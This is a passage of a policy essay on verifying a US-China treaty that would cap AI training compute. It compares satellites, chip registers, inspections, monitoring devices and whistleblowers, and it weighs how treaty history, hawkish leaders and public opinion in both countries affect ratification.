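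| H100s | Time to reach 10^25 operations | Time to reach 10^27 operations | Can satellites find the site? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 10 months | about 80 years | Rarely |
| 10,000 | about 1 month | about 8 years | Usually, unless the owner hides it |
| 100,000 | about 3 days | about 10 months | Almost always, though not with certainty |

A developer could easily break a training cap of 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold for closer oversight, at a site too small for satellites to spot. A cap of 10^27 would be much easier to monitor by satellite. In Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, the four treaty proposals that name a cap set it between 10^24 and 10^27. But as algorithms improve, developers need less computing to build a dangerous model, so the cap would have to fall, making satellites less useful.

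A government could also disguise a large site. Electricity records might expose it, but a smelter or a cryptocurrency mine can also draw a steady 10 megawatts, and the records usually belong to a utility in the suspected country. Baker and colleagues point out that someone hiding a data centre underwater might have to hire one of the few companies that have built one, so more people would know about it and could reveal it.

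When a country uses its own satellites to check an AI agreement, its people must trust their intelligence agencies, which rarely publish their best evidence. That trust is harder to give after the false American claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003. People in countries without good satellites have to trust what the American or Chinese government tells them. Baker and colleagues suggest that these countries could rely on the two powers to watch each other, because each has a strong reason to catch its rival cheating. But each also has a reason to accuse the other falsely, and an outsider would struggle to tell a false accusation from a true one.

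### Registers of chips

A register would record every advanced AI chip, its owner and its location. This is feasible for new chips because so few companies make them. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all the most advanced processors, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory they need. The Dutch company ASML is the only one that makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Officials could record each chip at the factory and track it to a data centre.

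Chips already in use are harder to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch's separate catalogue of large data centres covers only about 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further tracing would still leave around a million chips unaccounted for. A tenth of those chips, gathered in one cluster, could exceed a 10^27 cap in under a year.

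The register would depend heavily on companies in Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and the United States. Chinese officials would have to believe that those companies and their governments were registering all chips bound for American military sites. Americans would have to believe Chinese records of the chips China makes. Koopmanschap and Barten think that nobody could build a secret factory for frontier chips today, which helps, but the operator of a known factory could still under-report its output.

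A register intrudes more at home if it covers smaller clusters. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, propose a treaty led by the United States and China that would cap training runs and monitor any cluster with the power of more than 16 H100s. A cluster of that size would cost roughly half a million dollars, which many university departments could afford. Baker and colleagues would cover only clusters with thousands of chips, which would spare universities and small firms but leave more room for hidden or scattered computing.

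### Inspectors in data centres

Inspectors could compare the chips in a data centre with the register, check for hidden rooms, install cameras and seals, and ask the developer to repeat parts of a reported run. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include on-site inspectors. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates inspections as possible now, though labour-intensive and unable to monitor continuously. It rates the strictest audits, which would combine short-notice visits, destructive tests of sample chips and monitoring for active deception, as not yet feasible.

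Inspectors would need to examine only a small share of chips. Suppose China registers a million, each with a log that inspectors can trust, and secretly uses 100,000 of them for a run over the cap. If inspectors check 44 chips at random, they have a 99% chance of finding at least one that took part. If the run used only 10,000 chips, they would need to check 459 for the same chance. Making sure that nobody can forge the logs or swap the chips is harder. Random checks would also miss any chips that China never registered.

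Counting chips does not reveal what they are being used for. The same data centre may train a model one month and answer customers' questions the next. Changes in its power use can help distinguish training from other work, but to find out what a model was trained on or how much computing its training used, inspectors need access to code and data. That access could expose military secrets, as inspecting a missile factory could, but also the model itself and millions of people's private conversations.

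Distrust therefore increases the need for inspections while making people less willing to accept them. The voter in the earlier example gains 1 from a working treaty and loses 0.2 from a breach caught early. If this voter puts the chance of Chinese compliance at 25%, the treaty is worth only 0.10 even if inspectors catch every breach. If the voter also expects Chinese inspectors in American data centres to steal secrets worth more than 0.10, no amount of inspection will make the treaty attractive. A voter who puts compliance at 75% would gain 0.70 with perfect inspection, so could accept much more theft, and would probably expect less of it.

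Polls give only indirect evidence of what Americans would accept. In 1987 they favoured more extensive inspections, including Soviet inspections in the United States, by three to one, and in 2025 most supported an autonomous weapons treaty with UN inspections. Neither poll covered Chinese officials inspecting a private company's data centre.

### Devices on and beside chips

Devices could record how chips are used without a foreign official present. Some of the necessary functions already exist inside AI chips. With secure boot, a chip runs only software that carries an approved signature. Confidential computing encrypts data while the chip works on it and lets the chip sign a statement of what code it ran. Baker and colleagues think that functions inside the chip could eventually give the most exact evidence, but that security problems remain and older chips might need replacing.

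People who rely on these functions have to trust the chip's designer and manufacturer. Harack and colleagues explain that nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it, so a buyer cannot rule out a secret function. Governments already worry about this. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged location-tracking and remote-shutdown features in its H20 chip, after American legislators had proposed that exported chips should report their location. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. Americans would have the same worry about records from chips designed by Huawei.

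Separate devices avoid some of this problem. A network tap copies the data that passes between chips, and a sensor can measure their power use. Because these devices don't need the most advanced manufacturing, Harack and colleagues suggest the two countries could make them together or test them without opening the AI chips. They think designing, building and installing the devices might take as little as several months of focused work. Baker and colleagues are more cautious, because the strongest taps would require changes to the equipment next to the chips, and precise measurements might need a device for every chip, which would mean millions of devices.

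Cheaper sensors are less accurate. If they measured the work of a million chips to within 5%, a developer could hide the work of 50,000 chips, enough to break a cap of 10^25 operations in about six days or a cap of 10^27 in about 19 months. Engineers are still developing alternatives. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record the traffic into and out of a cluster without relying on a processor that both sides trust. This method covers only known clusters, so finding hidden ones would require other methods.

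Once the data is recorded, someone has to examine it without stealing it. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that both countries would build and guard together. Each developer would send its files there in encrypted form, software both sides had agreed on would test them, and the other side would see only the result. They judged that a treaty on data-centre computing was not verifiable in 2025 but could become so after five years of serious effort. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, concludes that the proposed mechanisms vary in maturity and need more testing, as well as talks with governments and industry.

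Few voters could judge whether a neutral data centre was secure, so they would have to believe the engineers who vouched for it, and the two countries' engineers might disagree. Voters would also have to accept permanent recording of computers they use every day. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare go further and include kill-switches, which could shut chips down. Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties to approve any such action, but many Americans would probably object to China being one of them.

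### Whistleblowers and staff interviews

Large training runs involve many people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 publicly named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. If each of 287 people had an independent 0.5% chance of reporting a breach, the chance that at least one would report it would be about 76%. With a team of 30, it would be 14%. A government that planned to cheat would choose a small, loyal team and watch it closely. It will need fewer people as AI systems take over more of the engineering.

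A whistleblower programme could start quickly because it needs no new hardware. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors meet staff regularly in private, so that nobody can tell who has reported something, and offer anonymity and financial rewards. Inconsistent answers in interviews might also expose a breach. More reliable lie detectors would help, but Baker and colleagues decline to recommend developing them because governments could abuse them. Harack and colleagues do not think evidence from staff is dependable enough to support an agreement by itself.

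Americans who relied on whistleblowers to check an agreement would have to believe that a Chinese engineer would risk prison, or worse, to inform foreign inspectors. Chinese officials could be more confident about leaks in the United States, where employees regularly talk to reporters. Americans would also have to let engineers discuss their employer's work with foreign inspectors, because doing so could otherwise breach their contracts or even the law.

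Several weak methods can be strong in combination. If satellites have a 40% chance of exposing a secret run in time, and whistleblowers and interviews have 30% each, the chance that at least one succeeds is 70.6%. That is just short of the 71.4% needed by a voter who thinks China is as likely to cheat as to comply. But the calculation assumes that the methods fail independently. Whistleblowers and interviews could both fail if a government frightened its engineers into silence, and the combined chance would then be closer to 58%.

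### How Congress limited chemical inspections

The closest precedent for letting international inspectors into American AI companies is the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. It covers ordinary chemical plants as well as military sites, because many of the chemicals used in weapons also have peaceful uses. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons make routine visits to declared plants, and any member country can request a challenge inspection of a site it suspects. The Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2003) called the convention's verification system the most extensive and intrusive of any arms control treaty.

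American officials had originally wanted inspections "any time, anywhere". The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, a paper by opponents of the treaty, complained that the United States had dropped this demand. As with the INF Treaty, the United States wanted to look everywhere abroad but ended up with tighter limits on what inspectors could see.

The Senate approved the convention on 24 April 1997 by 74 votes to 26, with 28 conditions. Several, from the text adopted by the U.S. Senate (1997), limited what inspectors could do in the United States:

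- If a company refused a routine inspection, the government first had to get an administrative search warrant from a judge.
- If the owner of a site refused a challenge inspection, the government needed a criminal warrant based on probable cause.
- No sample collected in the United States could go to a foreign laboratory.
- If an inspector leaked a company's secrets and caused it financial loss, the United States would withhold half its annual contribution unless the organisation lifted the inspector's legal immunity or settled the matter.

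Senators also voted to strike out five stricter conditions. One would have barred inspectors who came from countries that the United States considered sponsors of terrorism or recent violators of US non-proliferation laws. Another, printed in the Congressional Record (1997), would have required the president to certify that compliance was "effectively verifiable". By its definition, American intelligence would need high confidence that it could detect one metric ton of chemical agent within a year. The Arms Control Association's *Summary of the Senate Resolution of Ratification* reports that the five conditions would have prevented the president from ratifying the convention.

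The Senate approved the treaty despite openly doubting that the United States could catch cheating. One condition it adopted mentioned the intelligence agencies' "low level of confidence" that they could monitor compliance. Senators probably accepted this because the United States gave up little by joining, since Congress had already ordered the destruction of the American stockpile. A cap on training runs would require American companies to give up something they badly want to do, and senators would probably expect better monitoring in return.

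Congress then weakened the inspections further. Its implementing law of October 1998 lets the president refuse an inspection that "may cause a threat" to national security interests, a right the convention does not contain. According to the Congressional Research Service, critics warned that other countries would copy the exemption and that keeping samples in the United States would reduce confidence in the results. The exemption also gave countries with something to hide an argument for refusing inspections themselves. By 2022, the convention's 25th anniversary, no member had requested a challenge inspection, though this is probably less because of the American law than because accusing another government would harm relations.

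Congress would have even more reason to limit inspections of AI companies than of chemical plants. An inspector who learns part of a chemical process still needs a factory to use it, whereas a stolen AI model is a file that can run on any suitable cluster. If senators treated models as they treated chemical samples, American models could not be sent to a neutral data centre abroad. American officials would also need enough evidence to persuade a judge if a company refused a challenge inspection. When the suspicion came from Chinese intelligence, Beijing might drop the matter rather than reveal its sources.

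The chemical industry also made ratification easier. Many of the affected firms had helped to negotiate the convention, according to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997). An AI treaty would need similar support from developers, or senators would hear mainly opposition from them.

### Who could inspect

The United States and China could inspect each other directly. Each public would then rely on its own officials, which suits people who distrust the other side, but would also have to let in the other side's inspectors. Argentina and Brazil, once nuclear rivals, have done this since 1991 through a joint agency that sends each country's inspectors to the other's nuclear sites. But their relations were already improving when they set up the agency, and neither saw the other as its main military threat.

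A treaty can let each country reject individual inspectors, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does. This reassures a nervous public, but governments can abuse it. In September 2023 Iran barred several of the International Atomic Energy Agency's most experienced inspectors. The agency checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is the most common model for an AI inspectorate. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines the agency's methods one by one to see which might work for AI. The agency keeps accounts of nuclear material, visits sites, installs cameras and analyses samples. But it depends on what governments tell it and has often learned of violations from national intelligence services, as Baker and colleagues note. An AI agency would have the same weakness, and setting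 one up would take years.

People's views of the United Nations suggest how they might receive a new UN inspectorate. In Pew's 2024 survey, a median of 58% of people across 35 countries had a favourable view of the UN. In the United States, 52% did, with about seven in ten Democrats but only about a third of Republicans holding that view. In recent Gallup polls, only about a third of Americans said the UN was doing a good job. UN inspectors might therefore reassure people in many of the countries that host data centres but do little to win over the Republican senators whose votes a treaty would need. A body that presented itself as scientific might do better, since Americans in the Future of Life Institute's survey preferred that international scientific organisations make decisions about advanced AI.

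If a UN agency found a breach, it would probably report the breach to the Security Council, where the United States and China both have vetoes. Governments can also reject international inspectors' findings, as Russia did when the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons concluded that Syria, a Russian ally, had used chlorine and sarin against its own people. An agency's report would still be harder to dismiss than an accusation from the United States, especially for the public of a third country.

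A group of middle powers could also do the checking. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes that a network of national AI safety institutes oversee audits of developers. According to *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, a post by the commentator tomsmilton arguing that Britain should specialise in this work, Britain's institute was the only government body outside the United States with access to Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing. Americans usually rate Britain, Canada and Japan very highly in Gallup polls. But China regards all three as American allies, and almost 88% of Chinese respondents had a poor impression of Japan in a 2024 survey by the Japanese think tank Genron NPO. Singapore has good relations with both powers and would be easier for China to accept, though it is small and hosts many data centres.

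The United States and China have shared the choice of neutral inspectors before. The 1953 armistice in Korea created a commission to check that neither side brought in extra troops or weapons. The American-led side nominated Sweden and Switzerland, while North Korea and China nominated Poland and Czechoslovakia. Each side soon accused the other's nominees of bias, and the inspection teams stopped work in 1956. A panel for an AI agreement would have to avoid members whose security depended on either power, which would rule out most countries with strong AI expertise.

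Devices might be the least offensive means of inspection, since a sensor cannot recruit spies. amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* argues that verification technology would let the two countries slow AI development without trusting each other naively. But someone has to build and install the devices and decide what an odd reading means, and Harack and colleagues leave open whether human judgement would be necessary when automated systems give unclear results. The arrangement most likely to satisfy both publics is probably a mixture, in which jointly built devices do the routine recording and a small team of officials from both powers and a third country investigates alarms. Each public would then have people it trusted on the team, but would also have to admit people it didn't trust.

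### The trust that each method requires

The table lists the main gaps in each method and what each method requires of the public. Entries marked with an asterisk are inferences, and the rest are based on the verification literature or the record of earlier treaties.

| Method | Readiness | Main gap | Whom people must still believe | What people must accept at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company and state reports | Now* | Anything a government leaves out | The rival government and its developers* | Summaries of private work going to a rival* |
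| Satellites and intelligence | Now, for sites above about 10 megawatts | Small or disguised sites | Their own intelligence agencies, or another country's* | Almost nothing new* |
| Chip registers | Feasible for new chips | Perhaps a million existing chips | Chipmakers and the governments that supervise them* | Official records of who owns AI chips* |
| On-site inspection | Now, for basic visits | Undeclared sites | Inspectors, both to report honestly and to keep secrets* | Foreign officials in private data centres |
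| Functions inside chips | Several years for new functions | Older chips and secret flaws | Chip designers and manufacturers | Permanent recording of computer use* |
| Devices beside chips | Months to several years | Small runs within the margin of error | The engineers who build and vouch for the devices* | Permanent recording of computer use* |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Soon | Small, loyal teams | Employees of the rival's developers | Staff telling foreign inspectors about their work* |
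| International agency | Years* | Places and information that governments withhold | The agency's staff and the countries that supply its intelligence* | A foreign body with powers over private companies |

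## The view that leaders matter more than polls

Some political scientists doubt that voters judge treaties for themselves, which pessimists and supporters of verification both assume. They think most people know little about any particular agreement and take their opinion of it from politicians they already support, whose signals researchers call elite cues. If this is right, distrust of China would block an AI treaty only if prominent politicians used it against the treaty, and a president whom voters trusted on China could win many of them over.

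People pay little attention to treaties. In December 2010 the Senate was about to vote on New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. A majority of Americans supported it in a Pew poll, but 52% had heard only a little about it and 31% had heard nothing (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, *The Ratification Premium*, 2018). Senators often rely on other people's judgment of treaties. In 1979 the Democratic senator Lawton Chiles told a reporter that SALT II was so complicated that most senators had to find "somebody you can trust".

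People may also change their minds about a foreign leader when their own party's leader does. Gallup found that the share of Republicans with a favourable opinion of Vladimir Putin rose from 12% in 2015 to 32% in early 2017. Russia's behaviour had hardly improved over that period, but Donald Trump had repeatedly praised Putin during his presidential campaign.

### Why a hawk's word carries more

Hawks are leaders who favour confrontation with rivals, while doves favour compromise. According to an old saying, only Nixon could go to China, because a known anti-communist could make peace with communists without looking naive. Kreps and colleagues turned this idea into a formal model of treaty ratification and tested it on historical cases rather than in a survey.

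In the model, a president knows whether the rival will keep a treaty, but most senators don't. Each politician values a given level of military spending at

(1 − m) + g·m / (m + f)

where m is the share of national resources that goes to the military, f is the rival's share, and g is how much the politician cares about gaining an advantage over the rival. Hawks have a high g. Suppose the country spends 10% and its rival 4%, and a treaty would halve both. The table shows what the treaty is worth to a hawk with g = 1 and a dove with g = 0.25.

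| | No treaty | Treaty, rival complies | Treaty, rival cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk | 1.61 | 1.66 | 1.51 |
| Dove | 1.08 | 1.13 | 1.09 |

A hawk gains from signing only if the rival complies, while a dove, who already wanted to spend less, gains either way. Senators can therefore infer that the secret intelligence is reassuring when a hawk signs, but they learn much less when a dove does. On AI, a president who had always wanted to race ahead would be in the hawk's position, and one who wanted to slow the technology down regardless of China would be in the dove's.

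A hawkish president's signature can be much stronger evidence that the other side will comply than a dovish president's. Suppose a senator thinks China is as likely to break a cap on training runs as to keep it. Suppose also that a hawkish president would sign in 80% of the cases where China would comply and 10% of those where it would cheat, while a dovish president would sign in 95% and 80% respectively. If the hawk signs, the senator should put the chance of compliance at 89%, which is enough to accept the cap in the earlier example without checking. If the dove signs, the estimate rises only to 54%, and the senator would need inspections with about a 65% chance of catching a breach in time.

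A hawkish leader's signature is informative only because hawks are reluctant to sign. In the model, the most hawkish presidents sign no agreements because they will not make even the smallest concession the rival would accept.

### Experiments on hawks and doves

Mattes and Weeks (2019), in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*, tested the idea on the public with a series of survey experiments. Mattes and Weeks (2018) describe one of them, from April and May 2017, with a representative sample of 1,200 Americans. Respondents read about a fictional President Richards, in office in 2027 during great tension with China over the Arctic. The researchers randomly varied whether he was known as a hawk or a dove, whether he was a Republican or a Democrat, and whether he withdrew troops and cancelled military exercises or left things as they were.

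Withdrawing troops raised disapproval of the dove by 35 percentage points and of the hawk by only 12. The researchers then told respondents how China had reacted. If China took advantage of the withdrawal, the dove's ratings fell more than the hawk's. If China responded in a friendly way, the hawk was more popular than if he had done nothing, while the dove was still less popular. Respondents were more confident that conciliation served the national interest when a hawk offered it, and they came to see the conciliatory hawk as a moderate.

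The experiment involved China, which makes it more useful here than most. But its fictional President Richards withdrew troops without asking for anything in return, whereas an AI treaty would bind both sides and probably include inspections. Richards also faced no televised attacks from opponents, as a real president could.

A more recent experiment, in September 2023, tested leaders' power to raise alarm about China. Researchers gave American adults a summary of real intelligence warnings about China's military build-up, technology theft and subsidies, attributed to the Biden administration, the Trump administration or nonpartisan experts. A control group read nothing. Among the 3,335 respondents who identified with a party, the warnings increased support for tougher policies, such as higher military spending and less trade with China. The increase was similar among Democrats and Republicans,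 whichever source was named.

So politicians of either party can apparently turn suspicion of China into support for confrontation. But Republicans mostly did not respond more to Trump than to Biden, as they would have if people simply followed their own side. Four years earlier, the political scientist Rachel Myrick had found signs that a similar warning from Trump's administration pushed the parties apart. The 2023 researchers suggest that by then both parties already saw China as a threat. They did not test whether a leader can reassure people about China as easily as alarm them, and a president seeking support for a treaty would have to reassure them.

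### Nixon's opening to China

Richard Nixon had built his career on opposing communism when he announced, on 15 July 1971, that he would visit China. The United States had no diplomatic relations with Beijing, and the two countries had fought each other in Korea. Gallup found that about 5% of Americans had a favourable opinion of China in 1967, and 23% did in 1972, the year of the visit.

Nixon's visit to China in February 1972 was popular. Gallup found that almost everyone had heard of it and that about two-thirds thought it would do at least something for world peace. Approval of Nixon's performance rose from 49% in January to 56% in early March. So a large part of the public welcomed an opening to a government that most of them still disliked. The Republican congressman John Ashbrook ran against Nixon in that year's primaries, partly in protest at the China policy, and won about 10% of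 the vote in New Hampshire.

But part of the change in public opinion came before Nixon announced that he would visit China. In October 1970, 35% of Americans thought Communist China should have a seat at the United Nations. In May 1971, after an American table tennis team had toured China, 45% did, and supporters outnumbered opponents for the first time. Nixon may have acted when he did partly because opinion was already shifting.

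Nixon's opening to China also required very little from American voters. He and the Chinese leadership issued a joint statement that needed no Senate vote and imposed no limits that either side could secretly break. Jimmy Carter, a dove, formally recognised the People's Republic in 1979, and Congress responded with a law that committed the United States to supplying Taiwan with defensive weapons. A dovish president could therefore complete the opening that a hawk had begun, but he had less control over the terms.

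### New START and the price of ratification

Kreps and colleagues, who compared two pairs of similar treaties, argue that dovish presidents can get treaties through the Senate by making concessions. They first need the support of a senator who understands the subject and is more hawkish than the senators whose votes will decide the outcome. That senator can ask for something in return, usually more military spending in an area the treaty doesn't cover. Other senators can still believe the endorsement, even though they know about the concession, because a well-informed hawk would demand much more to support a treaty that the rival was going to break. Kreps and colleagues call this concession the ratification premium.

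| Treaty | President | Main price | Senate vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I agreements, 1972 | Nixon (Republican) | New submarines and bombers that he mostly wanted anyway | 88–2 |
| SALT II, 1979 | Carter (Democrat) | Higher defence spending, conceded reluctantly | None |
| Moscow Treaty, 2002 | George W. Bush (Republican) | Almost nothing | 95–0 |
| New START, 2010 | Barack Obama (Democrat) | About $85 billion for nuclear weapons over ten years | 71–26 |

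During the talks that produced SALT I, Nixon's aide Alexander Haig expected trouble from right-wing Republicans but noted that they had "nowhere else to go". Carter could not count on critics of SALT II in the same way. Senator Sam Nunn wanted defence spending to grow by at least 4 to 5% a year above inflation, and in December 1979 Carter, who had asked for 3%, agreed to about 4%. Kreps and colleagues think Carter was close to winning Senate approval until the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan two weeks later made the treaty look unsafe, however much he spent on defence.

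The Moscow Treaty and New START make a closer comparison because their terms were so similar. The Moscow Treaty had no inspections of its own, and the Democratic senator John Kerry called its verification a "gaping hole", but the Senate approved it unanimously. New START set a lower limit of 1,550 deployed warheads and included new inspections, yet it met strong resistance. Republicans argued that Obama, who had called for a world without nuclear weapons, was too eager for a deal to have bargained well.

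Obama offered $80 billion for modernising nuclear weapons when he sent the New START treaty to the Senate in May 2010, and added $4.1 billion in November after Republicans gained seats in the midterm elections. The administration had spent more than a year trying to win over Jon Kyl, whom his fellow Republicans trusted to negotiate on the treaty. When Kyl withdrew his support, it turned to Senator Bob Corker and to former Republican officials such as James Baker. Obama also wrote to the Senate that the treaty would not limit missile defence. The Senate attached conditions, including one that required the administration to seek talks with Russia about shorter-range nuclear weapons. About a third of the Republicans who voted supported the treaty.

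Relations with Russia had worsened since 2002 because of its 2008 invasion of Georgia, so Obama's reputation does not explain the whole difference. Some Republicans also wanted to deny him a victory. In the model, partisanship and sincere hawkishness have the same effect, and they are hard to tell apart in practice. Public opinion mattered little in either case, since most voters had barely heard of the treaty.

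Public opinion did not save New START either. Joe Biden and Putin extended it for five years in 2021, the only extension its text allowed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same, but the two governments reached no formal agreement. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, although nine in ten American voters wanted a new deal to keep or lower the limits. The modernisation programme that Obama had accepted in exchange for ratification continued after the treaty expired.

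Senators might also want a concession in return for approving an AI treaty, but a suitable one would be harder to choose. Obama could spend more on submarines without breaking New START. If senators asked for larger military AI projects in return for capping commercial ones, the concession could defeat the purpose of the cap and give China a reason to reject the treaty. Tighter controls on chip exports would also irritate Beijing. Money for missiles, or for the intelligence agencies that would monitor the treaty, would do less damage.

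### Republican opinion in 2026

Trump should be a good test of these ideas. His supporters are more hostile to China than other Americans are, he has imposed heavy tariffs on Chinese goods, and he met Xi Jinping three times between May and November 2026. Americans have warmed somewhat to both China and Xi since 2023. If voters follow their leaders, most of the recent warming should have been among Republicans.

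The figures by party suggest otherwise. The table uses Pew data from *Americans’ views of China have grown somewhat more positive in recent years* (Silver and Clancy, 2026). Each party includes people who lean towards it.

| Share of Americans, % | Spring 2024 | Spring 2025 | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans with a favourable view of China | 9 | 16 | 18 |
| Democrats with a favourable view of China | 21 | 26 | 34 |
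| Republicans who call China an enemy | 59 | 45 | 44 |
| Democrats who call China an enemy | 28 | 22 | 14 |

Republicans became much less hostile to China between 2024 and 2025, when Trump replaced Biden. But Trump was raising tariffs on China in spring 2025, so they weren't following a friendly signal from him. They may have felt less threatened because they trusted the new president to handle China. Over the following year Republican opinion barely changed, while Democrats kept warming. Only 11% of Democrats had confidence in Trump's decisions on China, and some may have softened towards the country because he was attacking it.

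Silver and Clancy's figures predate the three summits of 2026, so they can't show the effects of those meetings. Later evidence is mixed. Kafura (2026), in *As Fears of China Wane, Americans Favor Greater Engagement with Beijing*, reported in September that more than half of Americans supported cooperation and engagement with China, including a growing number of Republicans. In Chicago Council on Global Affairs surveys, only 28% of Republicans preferred engagement to limiting China's rise in 2024, rising to 33% in 2025, while the share of Democrats rose from 47% to 66%.

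On trade, Republicans seem to have followed Trump's tariffs more than his diplomacy. Michigan Public (2026) reported in May, as Trump prepared to visit Beijing, that three-quarters of Republicans wanted higher tariffs on Chinese goods, up from 67% a year earlier, and that six in ten wanted less trade with China even if prices rose. Yet majorities of Americans would accept lower tariffs if China bought more American farm goods, according to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Americans Say US Tariffs on China Have Been Bad for Both Nations* (2026). People can evidently support both a tough policy and a deal that relaxes it.

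The meetings did not make Americans as a whole see China as friendlier. YouGov's *Americans are divided about Trump's meeting with Xi and Putin* (2026) reports a poll taken just after the November summit, in which 28% called China an enemy and 32% called it unfriendly. The total of 60% is slightly higher than the 54% in YouGov's May survey, though the six-point difference could be mostly chance.

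Trump's reputation as a hawk may also be fading. Newsweek's *Poll of the day* (2026) reports that at the November meetings he chose not to raise alleged espionage involving the chipmaker Nvidia or China's support for Iran and Russia, and pointed out that the United States spies too. A hawk's endorsement is valuable because people assume he would refuse a bad deal. If they come to think that Trump wants good relations with Xi for their own sake, they will see his signature on an AI treaty as weaker evidence that the deal is good. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz doubted in 2018 that Trump had a hawk's advantage even in his talks with North Korea. Still, 71% of Republicans trusted his decisions on China in March 2026, and no Democratic president would start with anything like that much Republican trust.

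### Does public opinion constrain Beijing?

Goldfien (2025), in *To Agree or Not to Agree*, argues that hawks are better placed to make peace if they face elections, and doves if they don't. An elected leader must persuade voters that peace is wise, and hawks do that better. A leader who doesn't need votes, such as Xi, can do without the public's confidence, so willingness to compromise matters more, and doves have more of it. Goldfien finds this pattern in the end of the Cold War, with Reagan and Gorbachev, and in the peace between Egypt and Israel, with Menachem Begin and Anwar Sadat. Both cases paired an elected hawk with an unelected dove and ended in agreement, so they can't show how often such pairs fail.

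Leaders who don't face elections can still be in danger at home. Islamist soldiers killed Sadat in 1981, partly because he had made peace with Israel, and hardliners tried to overthrow Gorbachev ten years later. Goldfien notes that some autocrats answer to other members of the elite, who are usually well informed about foreign affairs. A Chinese leader's reputation for toughness would therefore impress those elites less than an American president's would impress voters. Chinese generals worried about foreign inspectors could matter more to an AI agreement than Chinese public opinion.

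The Chinese public still matters, however. In *Powerful Patriots* (2014), the political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss examined when the government allows protests against foreign countries. It allowed them in 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. In 2001, after a Chinese fighter collided with an American spy plane, it prevented protests and released the plane's crew after 11 days. Protests can spread or turn against the government, so allowing them can show foreign negotiators that it would be risky for Beijing to back down, while preventing them leaves it room to compromise.

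Researchers have also looked for audience costs in China, meaning the approval a leader loses by backing away from a public threat or commitment. In *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* (2019), Weiss and Allan Dafoe used two survey experiments about China's territorial disputes. Respondents disapproved more of inaction when the government had explicitly threatened force. But vague threats that the government didn't carry out increased approval, and so did explanations that presented restraint as a route to later success. In *Can China Back Down?* (2018), Kai Quek and Alastair Iain Johnston likewise found that the government could soften opposition to a retreat with the right justification.

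The Chinese government therefore has considerable freedom to agree to an AI treaty, provided it doesn't appear to have given in to American pressure. The public doesn't seem to demand confrontation. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Chinese Public Wants a Balanced Approach to the United States* reports that 83% of Chinese respondents said the United States was not a friend. But the Council's *Chinese Public Values Global Leadership More than Americans Do* reports that 61% of Chinese respondents favoured cooperating with the US when possible and limiting its influence when necessary, almost the same share as among Americans. Inspections of Chinese data centres would be most likely to cause trouble, because Chinese schools and state media teach people to resent the privileges that foreign powers once forced on China. None of these experiments concerned inspections or AI, and respondents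 may have hidden disapproval of the government.

### Where leaders' influence stops

Leaders sway public opinion most when nobody contradicts them. The gap between the parties' feelings towards China has reached 16 points, the largest in 50 years of surveys, according to The Star's *Rise in Republicans wary of China as bipartisan agreement lessens* (2026). Democrats who like the idea of an AI treaty might still attack one that Trump had signed. *Americans Want to Outperform China, Not Fight It* (Sagatelova and Guha, 2026), a memo from the centre-left think tank Third Way, found that 69% of voters wanted to work with China where the countries' interests align. It also advised Democrats to be consistently tough on China over jobs and trade, because voters trusted Republicans more to manage the relationship. A Democrat who took that advice could easily present an AI cap as a gift to Chinese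 developers.

Kreps and colleagues expect polarisation to hurt Democratic presidents most, because it moves them further apart politically from the senators whose votes they need and makes ratification harder. They also expect it to push presidents towards executive agreements.

The theory also requires a leader who wants an agreement. Trump has resisted slowing AI down, and a president who believes that America must stay ahead will not use his credibility as a hawk to sell a cap. Polls might instead matter by making it politically damaging for him to refuse, though they had little such effect with the test ban or New START.

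Foreign publics are the hardest for a president to persuade. China and Xi are now more popular than the United States and Trump in many countries, so Trump's endorsement of an AI treaty could reduce its appeal in some of the countries that would have to host inspectors. A reputation as a hawk may also hurt a president abroad. In a 2021 survey experiment, Americans read that a Russian leader had closed one of his country's seven Arctic military bases. About 30% wanted the United States to close bases in return when the leader was a hawk, compared with about 46% when he was a dove. Brazilians or Malaysians might be just as suspicious of an American hawk proposing a treaty, and their own leaders would have to vouch for it.

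## The view, drawn from climate diplomacy, that agreements should ask for little trust

Some people who follow climate diplomacy think governments that distrust each other should begin with loose agreements that many countries join, rather than with binding limits. Each country sets its own target and reports on its progress, an approach known as pledge and review. Such an agreement needs little trust because no country has to promise more than it is willing to do. Supporters also hope that years of reports and meetings will teach governments what to expect from each other, so that stricter rules become possible later.

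The earlier condition for signing, p > L / (B + L), shows why this could work. If every country must meet the same strict limit, one that complies while others cheat may lose a lot. If each country chooses its own target, it can pick one it would be content to meet whatever the others do, which brings L close to zero. When L is a twentieth of B, it is enough for a government to think there is about a 5% chance that others will comply.

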